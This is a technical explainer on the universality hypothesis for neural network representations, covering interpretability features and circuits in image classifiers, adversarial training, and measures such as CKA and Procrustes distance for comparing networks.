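# The universality hypothesis for neural network representations and its modified form for adversarially robust networks

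## What does the universality hypothesis claim?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different neural networks, trained on the same data or for the same task, learn similar features, representations or circuits. It is part of the study of how trained networks work internally, and its best-known statement, from 2020, is about networks that classify images. A narrower version from 2022 covers only networks trained to withstand inputs altered to fool them.

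### Networks, layers and representations

A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes takes each photograph as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the work on this question uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

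Between input and output lie the layers. Each layer is a set of neurons, and each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. Most of these networks replace a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the activations in the previous layer, the $w_i$ are the weights, and $b$ is a constant specific to the neuron. Most of these studies use convolutional networks, in which a neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The network applies the same weights at every position, so one neuron can detect the same pattern anywhere in the photograph.

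A network's weights start out as random numbers (the random initialization), and training then changes them. A program feeds labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network classifies well. A second run from different random numbers ends with different weights and, usually, much the same accuracy. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether the two networks compute the same things with differently numbered neurons or have little in common apart from the score.

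A layer's representation of a photograph is the list of its neurons' activations for that photograph. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the penultimate layer (the last one before the final classifier) has 4,096 neurons, so it represents each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers. Running 10,000 photographs through the network produces a matrix with 10,000 rows, one per input, and 4,096 columns, one per neuron. Most comparisons of networks in the later, narrower debate use the penultimate layer because its activations are the final classifier's only input. Each class score is a weighted sum of those activations.

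### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based on thousands of hours studying neurons in one image classifier, InceptionV1, describes a progression from edges and curves in the early layers to wheels and floppy ears in the later ones. In the simplest case, one neuron detects one feature, but many neurons respond to several different things, and *Zoom In* calls these polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the essay finds no subtle property that the three share.

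Polysemantic neurons are the reason for defining a feature more generally, as a direction in a layer's activations. If $r(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, and $v$ is a list of coefficients, one per neuron, then the feature's value is the weighted sum

$$f(x) = v \cdot r(x)$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. Later evidence supports the broader definition. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to reexamine the early layers of InceptionV1. These auxiliary networks express a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a larger set. Gorton found that at least some neurons that were uninterpretable on their own help represent interpretable features. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron will therefore miss some of what they share.

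A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, which together carry out a computation. For example, a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars through strong positive input from wheel features at the bottom of its patch and window features at the top. In another circuit, a detector for a large curve in a given orientation has positive weights to detectors for smaller curves in the same orientation and negative weights to detectors for the opposite orientation. The positive weights are arranged along a curve, so the circuit in effect tests at each point whether a short piece of curve is tangent to the large one.

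### The claim and the first evidence for it

*Zoom In* makes three claims that it labels speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The last is universality. The essay models these claims on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might prove wrong.

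Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already studied the question in networks of a single architecture in *Convergent Learning* (2015). The 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues added a different kind of evidence. Earlier comparisons had mostly inferred that neurons in two networks detect the same thing if their activations rise and fall together over many photographs. Olah and colleagues point out that neurons can be correlated even when they detect importantly different features. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's whole body will correlate strongly because photographs with fur often have dogs in them. Their remedy is to characterize a feature thoroughly in one network, then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, appears in many others. For circuits, one would also have to show the same pattern of weights between matching features.

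Curve detectors are the feature they had characterized best. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, a family of neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Several tests support this description. When researchers start from noise and adjust an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves. When they rotate a photograph that excites one detector, that detector stops firing and the detector for the neighbouring orientation starts. When they set the weights by hand to implement curve detection, the resulting neurons behave much like the learned ones.

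The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* tested one neuron of the family further. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the activations. His labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron fired. Simple drawn curves excited such neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average. When activations are weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output, and the article attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. That explanation is plausible for at least part of the rest, since Cammarata missed subtle curves that later visualizations brought out. The network was trained only to name the class of the object in a photograph, not to find curves.

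The second example is high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as happens where a sharp object stands against a blurred background. They are in some ways a better example than curve detectors because nobody expected them, so it is harder than it is with curves to argue that people find them everywhere because they go looking for them.

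*Zoom In* shows both families of features in four differently designed networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch for the paper. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) found that the detectors sit at nearly the same relative depth in each network examined, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. It also found that they are built the same way. In InceptionV1, the weights into every such detector separate into two groups, one from neurons that respond to fine texture anywhere and one from neurons that respond to smooth areas anywhere, with the two groups arranged on opposite sides. Decomposing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave the same two components. This is evidence about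 circuits as well as features, and little such evidence exists.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal and said that they had not yet invested enough in comparing networks. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably true, but left open whether the recurrence of some low-level features was "the exception or the rule." Their caution was right. All the examples come from early layers, where the range of useful things to detect in a natural photograph may be narrow, and researchers already accepted that the first layer of nearly any vision network fills up with edge-like filters. Finding a known feature again in three more networks also reveals nothing about the features of those networks that have no counterpart, so it cannot show whether the shared features make up most of a layer or a small part of it. That requires comparing whole layers.

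### What "the same" can mean

The order of neurons within a layer never counts as a difference, because swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Beyond that, researchers have meant at least four things by calling two layers or two networks the same.

Universality may mean that networks make the same predictions. Two networks agree on a photograph if they assign it the same class, and their agreement is the share of inputs on which they do so. Equally accurate networks can still disagree. If two networks each classify 80% of photographs correctly, they could agree on all of them, or on as few as 60% if they never fail on the same photograph. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, regard predictions as one of the most direct places to look for universality and arguably the most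 relevant in practice, since predictions are what users get from a classifier.

Another meaning is the same geometry. Each photograph is a point in the space of a layer's activations, and two networks share a geometry if they arrange the points alike, with huskies near wolves and both far from fire engines. Individual neurons need not match at all. Suppose that one network has a neuron with activation $c$ for curves and another with activation $f$ for fur, while a second network has two neurons with the activations

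$$\frac{c+f}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c-f}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This example ignores the rule that turns negative sums into zero. Neither neuron of the second network detects curves or fur, but the second network's layer is a rotated copy of the first's, so the distance between any two photographs is the same in both. In course notes titled *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) make a corresponding distinction between recent research in which networks converge on the same vectors and research in which only the pattern of similarities between inputs converges.

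The example also shows that whether two networks share features depends on how a feature is defined. The two networks share no features if features are neurons, but they share all of them if features are directions, because adding the second network's two activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $c$ exactly. Real layers are never exact rotations of each other, though, and an approximate match in geometry is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. For example, one network might recognize dogs by the texture of their fur and another by the shape of their ears. These features occur together in ordinary photographs, so both networks will place the dogs in one cluster and their geometries will look alike. Klabunde and colleagues therefore distinguish the representation a network produces from the mechanism that produces it, meaning the input features the network relies on and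 the processing that turns them into a representation.

The strictest version of the hypothesis claims that different networks learn the same circuits. Two networks may detect the same feature but compute it differently. For example, a network could build high-low frequency detectors in at least two ways. It could combine texture neurons that have no preferred orientation and get the orientation from their arrangement, or it could start from neurons that already have a preferred orientation. InceptionV1 uses the first method almost entirely. If AlexNet had used the second, the feature would have been universal but the circuit would not. Comparisons of circuits are still rare, but *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) examines the broader question of which layer-to-layer processing steps different vision networks share.

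Sameness in one of these four senses guarantees little about the others, unless two networks have all their circuits in common, down to the exact weights. In that case they compute the same function and are also the same in the other three senses. Otherwise, two networks can have nearly identical penultimate layers and still predict different classes, because each applies its own final classifier to that layer. They can also predict the same classes for unrelated reasons.

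A separate question is which differences between networks would make their similarity surprising. The smallest difference is in random initialization, where the networks share an architecture, data and training procedure but start with different weights. Networks can also differ in architecture, meaning the number, size and wiring of their layers. AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights and ResNetV2-50 has around fifty, so a feature that appears in both can hardly be an accident of one design. The data and the task can differ too, and in practice they tend to change together. A network trained on Places365 has seen different photographs from one trained on ImageNet and has learned to name scenes instead of objects.

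Published statements of the universality hypothesis differ in scope and strength. *Zoom In* (2020) applies it across models and tasks. Klabunde and colleagues (2025), citing that essay, state it as the claim that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar. Their version is limited to a single task but requires much more similarity, and they add that it is unlikely to hold in a strict sense. A few detectors that recur in early layers are consistent with the *Zoom In* version but do almost nothing to establish the later one.

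### Why it matters whether the claim holds

The hypothesis is of practical interest for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes and how. This work is slow. Cammarata's 800 hand-sorted images were used to study a single neuron, in a network that was already old by the standards of the field. Researchers would have to start again with the next network unless it has the same neuron.

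*Zoom In* uses an analogy with biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would concentrate on a few species that mattered for other reasons. Similarly, if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few networks of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. If it held in its strongest form, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up each new network in it. The paper also allows for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons transfer between networks. In its view, circuits would still be worth studying if universality were false, but the answer would change which studies were worth doing.

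Three years later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) made the same argument with the same caution. He thought universality was likely to hold at least to some extent, in which case each universal feature that researchers identify would help them understand networks that do not exist yet. His larger aim was safety. He hoped that a full inventory of a model's features might one day support claims about everything the model could do, such as that it will never lie, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. Such an inventory would take far less work if large parts of it also applied to the next model.

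The usefulness of a positive result depends on the kind of similarity it shows. Knowing that two networks agree on 95% of photographs does not help researchers apply a circuit diagram of one to the other. Similar geometry helps somewhat, because a direction found in one network probably has a counterpart in the other that researchers can search for. An explanation of one network applies unchanged to the other only if they share the same features and circuits.

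### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In the experiments with drawn curves, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the activations of curve detectors by several standard deviations. *Curve Detectors* concludes that these neurons are fragile and traces the same fragility back to the edge-like filters near the input.

Whole networks are similarly vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a network misclassifies them. A network may classify a photograph correctly, then misclassify it after a change that a person cannot see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took this as a sign that networks were not learning the underlying concepts robustly.

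Finding such a change is an optimization problem. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its correct class, $f$ for the network, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change, a list of 150,528 small numbers to add to the values of the photograph. The worst change within the limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

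The formula selects the change, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the network do worst on the correct class. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. Mądry and colleagues used $p = \infty$, which limits the largest change to any single value. Studies of universality mostly use $p = 2$, the Euclidean distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Adversarial training uses these attacks as teaching material. It runs as follows.

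1. Draw a batch of labelled photographs from the training set.
2. For each photograph, work out how the loss would respond to a small change in every value, and move all the values a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to the limit. Return to step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Feed the altered photographs through the network, compute the loss against the original, correct labels, and shift the network's weights so as to lower it.
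5. Start again at step 1 with the new weights.

Steps 2 and 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent. Klabunde and colleagues used three rounds of it, each of length two thirds of $\epsilon$. The attack has to run afresh for every batch, because a change that fooled the network a thousand steps earlier may no longer do so. It also makes training expensive: with three rounds of attack for each update of the weights, the computer does roughly four times the work. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a single problem, in which an attacker maximizes inside and the training minimizes outside:

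$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over photographs and their labels. If the inner maximum is small for a given photograph, then by definition no allowed change does much damage to it. The catch is that the attack in steps 2 and 3 only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked how bad the approximation was by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, for several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist, but methods that follow the gradient seem unlikely to find it.

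The resulting networks are only partly robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the best network in the 2017 paper classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was above 89%. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, and a network needs to be larger to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images well.

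How large is $\epsilon$ in terms of what one would see? The highest setting in the ImageNet comparisons by Klabunde and colleagues is an $\epsilon$ of 3, in Euclidean distance. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, a change of that size comes to

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{3}{388} \approx 0.008$$

per value, on the scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and 0.008 is about two of those steps, which hardly anyone would notice. An attacker need not spread the change evenly, though. The same budget pays for turning three pixels from black to pure white and leaving the rest alone, because that changes nine values by 1 each and the square root of 9 is 3. The lower settings in the same study, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, come to less than one brightness step per value when spread evenly.

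The effect of a given $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, so an $\epsilon$ of 1 amounts to between four and five brightness steps per value, and an $\epsilon$ of 3 would amount to about fourteen. Klabunde and colleagues stopped at 1 on that dataset because of the low resolution.

In this literature, a network that has gone through adversarial training is called robust, and one trained in the ordinary way, with an $\epsilon$ of 0, is called standard. Much of the later work relies on a public collection of networks from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman et al., 2020). Salman and colleagues trained standard and robust networks of several architectures from scratch with the same optimizer settings, so a standard and a robust network of the same architecture differ mainly in whether steps 2 and 3 took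 place.

A standard network may rely on any pattern in the pixels that helps it name the class, including patterns so faint that a change of two brightness steps would erase or reverse them, and two standard networks may rely on different patterns. Adversarial training penalizes networks of any architecture for relying on such faint patterns, which leaves fewer ways to solve the task. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) compared robust and standard networks and, from the results, proposed the modified universality hypothesis. It states that when training imposes a sufficient constraint, such as adversarial robustness, networks converge on similar representations regardless of architecture, random initialization and other details of training.

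## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

To compare two networks, researchers run the same photographs through both and collect a matrix of activations from each. The matrices cannot be compared entry by entry, because neurons come in arbitrary order and column 17 of one does not correspond to column 17 of the other. The matrices may also differ in shape. For example, the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, half as many as AlexNet's. Sorting the columns into the best order would not be enough, because one layer may be a rotated copy of the other.

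Any measure of similarity therefore has to disregard some differences and count others, and a good part of the result depends on that choice.

### Which differences should not count?

The mildest change to a layer is a reordering of its neurons. Reordering is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which is any combination of rotations and reflections. An orthogonal transformation replaces the activation matrix $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q^\top Q = I$, and leaves the distance between the points representing any two photographs unchanged. Multiplying all activations by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant to one neuron's activations, also preserves the arrangement of the points. An invertible linear transformation can distort the arrangement badly, because it can stretch some directions a thousandfold and squeeze others, as long as it flattens none completely.

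A similarity measure should arguably disregard even an arbitrary invertible linear transformation $A$ of the activations $X$. The next layer multiplies the activations by its weights $W$, so if $X$ becomes $XA$ and the weights become $A^{-1}W$, the product is still $XW$ and the network's output is the same. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a standard statistical method that several early comparisons of networks used, is unaffected by such transformations. It finds the weighted sum of one network's neurons and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations.

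*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections to measures that are unaffected by invertible transformations. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are photographs, an invertible transformation can generally turn any representation into any other, so such a measure gives every pair of networks the same score. Second, these measures discard the relative scale of different directions, which carries information. Networks trained from different random initializations tend to have the same few directions of large variation, and gradient descent is itself sensitive to how the activations are stretched. The paper concludes that a measure should be unaffected by orthogonal transformations and overall scaling, but not by any broader class of transformations.

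To check this, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, took each layer of one copy and looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they proposed, identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression was right 45.4% of the time and five variants of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%, where guessing would give about 10%. The gap was much smaller in transformers, a different type of network, where all the measures did reasonably well. The test only checks whether the correct layer ranks first, so it supports using CKA to rank similarities but gives little idea of what a particular score, such as 0.8, means.

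### Linear CKA

Linear CKA avoids matching neurons by comparing pairs of inputs.

1. Run $n$ inputs through both networks to obtain the matrices $X$ and $Y$.
2. Subtract from each column its mean, so that every neuron averages zero.
3. Within each network, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, both of size $n \times n$ however many neurons the layers have. A large entry means that the network represents those two inputs alike.
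4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if the pairs that one network places together are also together in the other.
5. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

The sum in step 4 equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ stands for the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The whole calculation then becomes

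$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The entries of $Y^\top X$ are, up to a constant factor, the covariances between each neuron of one network and each neuron of the other. So CKA measures how closely the networks match in which inputs they represent as similar or, equivalently, how strongly their neurons vary together in total.

Numbers for a rotated pair of neurons, like the curve and fur detectors described earlier, show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that network A has two uncorrelated neurons $x$ and $y$, each with variance 1. Network B has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

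$$b_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each neuron of B has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each neuron of A, except that $b_2$ and $x$ correlate at $-0.71$. The best match between individual neurons is 0.71, so no neuron of A accounts for more than half the variance of any neuron of B. For CKA, the numerator is the sum of the four squared covariances, each ½, which is 2. The denominator is also $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2} = 2$, so the score is exactly 1.

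Whether the two layers are the same depends on the measure. There is some reason to care about individual neurons, though, because rotating the activations before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, changes its output.

### Procrustes, nearest neighbours and topology

Klabunde and colleagues used CKA and three other measures to test the modified universality hypothesis. All four treat two layers as equivalent if they differ only by rotation, reflection, scale or translation, so all four give a perfect score on the example above. Their scores differ when the match is imperfect, as it always is in practice.

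Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the idea of a rotated copy literally. It rotates one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over the orthogonal matrices, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. Before computing the distance, Klabunde and colleagues pad the narrower layer with columns of zeros and scale both matrices to size 1. If $Q$ may only reorder neurons, the distance in the 45-degree example is 0.77 instead of 0.

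Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. This is useful for claims about whole families of networks. Klabunde and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity score, $(2-d)/2$, which nominally runs from 0 to 1. But when both matrices have size 1, the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the score can't fall below about 0.29, and a score of 0.5 indicates less similarity than it would on a scale that started at 0.

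Jaccard similarity compares only each input's nearest neighbours. For every photograph $i$, it takes the set $\mathcal{N}_i(X)$ of the $k$ photographs that the first network represents most similarly, takes the corresponding set for the second network, and divides the overlap by the union:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_i(X) \cap \mathcal{N}_i(Y)|}{|\mathcal{N}_i(X) \cup \mathcal{N}_i(Y)|}$$

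Klabunde and colleagues set $k$ to 10. If two networks share five of a photograph's ten neighbours, that photograph scores 5/15, or 0.33. This is far above the score of around 0.0005 that two unrelated networks would get with 10,000 photographs.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes representation topology divergence, which compares how inputs cluster in two networks. The method computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and rescales the distances so that the two networks are comparable. It then links any two inputs closer than a threshold and gradually raises the threshold, so that isolated points join into groups and the groups merge. The divergence adds up the ranges of thresholds over which groups are connected in one network but still separate in the other. By default, the method averages the result over ten random subsets of 500 inputs.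 Zero means the representations are equivalent, and larger values mean they are less similar. Because the measure has no fixed upper limit, it is better suited to following a trend than to judging how similar two networks are.

CKA and Procrustes are global measures. The broad layout of all the inputs determines their scores, and large distances count most. Jaccard is local, so moving a cluster of photographs relative to the others doesn't change the score as long as the neighbours within the cluster stay the same. Topology divergence uses distances at many scales, and Klabunde and colleagues treat Jaccard as the only local measure of the four.

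CKA also has a local version, which replaces the dot product with a score that drops off quickly with distance. In the layer-matching test, its narrowest setting found the right layer 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that local CKA also needed 30,000 images to give stable values, while linear CKA needed 10,000, because fine detail depends more on which images are in the set.

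### What can distort a CKA score

Most of CKA's known faults follow from how it weights the directions in a layer. Its formula can be rewritten in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

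The $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the components of the two networks, and $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle$ measures how closely a component of one aligns with a component of the other. CKA multiplies the variances of aligned components, so a large component that both networks share is weighted roughly by the square of its variance. Suppose that two layers have 21 components each, one with variance 100 and twenty with variance 1. If they share the large component and nothing else, CKA is 10,000/10,020, or 0.998, while the converted Procrustes score is 0.71. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general result that CKA depends on the square of the variance of an altered component, while a measure closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself.

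A few inputs can create a dominant principal component. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, investigated why CKA made long runs of successive layers in very deep or wide networks look almost identical. They found that most images had small values on the first principal component, while a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the blocks of similar layers in all three training runs they examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

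This distorts comparisons by making similarity look too high or too low. Within one network, the blue images made different layers look alike. When images with blue backgrounds dominate one network and images with white backgrounds dominate another, CKA between the two is low regardless of how the networks represent the other images. The problem occurs in networks that are large relative to their training data, and Nguyen and colleagues did not find dominant images in networks without the blocks.

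Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, deliberately changed the CKA score. They took a network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and shifted a subset of them in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. One linear classifier still classified both the original and shifted versions with over 90% accuracy, but the CKA between them fell to nearly zero. Moving the representation of a single image far enough had a similar effect.

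Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to keep its outputs while matching chosen CKA values. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. They could also make the chart of layer similarities look like a Christmas tree. The training did not specify how the representations should change, but when they plotted the altered representations, part of one class had moved away from everything else, much as in the shifts they had made by hand.

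Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work, and that many applications may never encounter these changes. Their experiments show that a CKA score can fail to reflect a network's behaviour, but not that ordinary or adversarial training causes this mismatch.

The choice of inputs is a more common problem, because two photographs with similar pixels usually have similar activations in the early layers of any network, even one with random weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used 20 CIFAR-10 images to compare the first layers of two networks scrambled with random noise, and found a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it scored only 0.95. To correct for this, they computed the similarity of every pair of images from the raw pixels and subtracted the part of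 each network's similarity table that those pixel similarities could predict. The scores then fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often trained pairs scored clearly above random ones. Averaged over the network's blocks, the proportion was 24% with plain CKA and 50% with the correction. Beyond the fourth block, neither version separated the two groups. The correction therefore matters most in early layers, whereas the robustness studies mainly use the penultimate layer.

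The sample of 20 images may also have contributed to the 0.99. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard CKA score approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. For pure noise with $p$ neurons in each layer and $n$ inputs, the expected score is about $p/(n+p)$. With 4,096 neurons, that is 0.80 for 1,000 photographs and still 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary along far fewer effective directions, so the bias is usually smaller, and a corrected estimator removes it. By contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the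 number of dimensions they share. With ten shared dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03.

Published similarity scores are not always comparable. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that different versions of CKA gave different values on the same synthetic data.

### Testing the measures against known differences

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed comparing measures by whether they track differences that matter for a network's performance. They altered representations or varied the random seed, trained simple classifiers on the resulting representations, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well, while CKA and CCA often did poorly. CKA barely changed when they deleted low-variance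 components, even when the deletion substantially reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on networks trained on CIFAR-10, counting a deletion as detected once it produced a larger difference than a change of random seed did. The average detection threshold was 99% for CKA, 96% for topology divergence and 90.25% for the paper's own measure.

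*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks that differ only in their seed. Three others use groups of networks deliberately trained in different ways, with partly random labels, artificial shortcut features that give away the label, or varying amounts of altered training data. A good measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers are rated as more similar than distant ones.

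No measure ranked first for language, vision and graphs alike. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard was the best overall for vision, and Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains. The results for one vision network, a ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, show how uneven the measures' performance is. A perfect score is 1 in every row.

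| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | Topology divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tracks differences in predictions | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Separates networks by random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separates networks by shortcut use | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separates networks by altered training data | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
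| Orders layers by distance | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

CKA does better here than one would expect from its overall rank in vision or its faults. The second row matters more for universality. It shows that among networks that differ only in their seed, even the best of the four measures only weakly indicates whether two networks make the same predictions.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) studies whether a network's output changes predictably when its input does. Relabelling the outputs without losing any information made CKA drop sharply, but mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, stayed at its maximum. Whether a measure should disregard such relabelling, and so whether the drop counts against CKA, depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kornblith and colleagues had already rejected mutual information for comparing representations because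 it is the same for any two layers in a network whose layers are all invertible, and so can't distinguish between them.

All four measures got perfect scores for detecting when networks relied on different shortcuts, but Klabunde, Wald and colleagues had placed the shortcuts at random on the test images, which broke the link between each shortcut and its class. These links remain intact in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on dogs' fur and one that relies on their ears can still score as alike. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 by comparing networks on inverted images, which they altered until a chosen network represented them almost as it represented a different photograph.

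## How alike are ordinarily trained networks?

The easiest test of the universality hypothesis is to compare two networks that differ only in their random initialization. If their representations differ, those of networks with different designs are unlikely to be more alike. Most studies of standard networks therefore start with this case. Their results range from near-complete similarity to almost none, and much of this variation comes from what they compare.

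### Neurons

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different initializations. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. In the convolutional layers, they counted neurons that apply the same weights at different positions as a single neuron, so the first layer has 96 neurons and the third has 384. They then computed each neuron's correlation with every neuron in the same layer of another network, over all the validation photographs, and kept the highest correlation.

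Many neurons had no good match. In the first convolutional layer, 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, because two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. The best pairs, however, had correlations near 1. Using mutual information instead of correlation changed little, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer staying the same.

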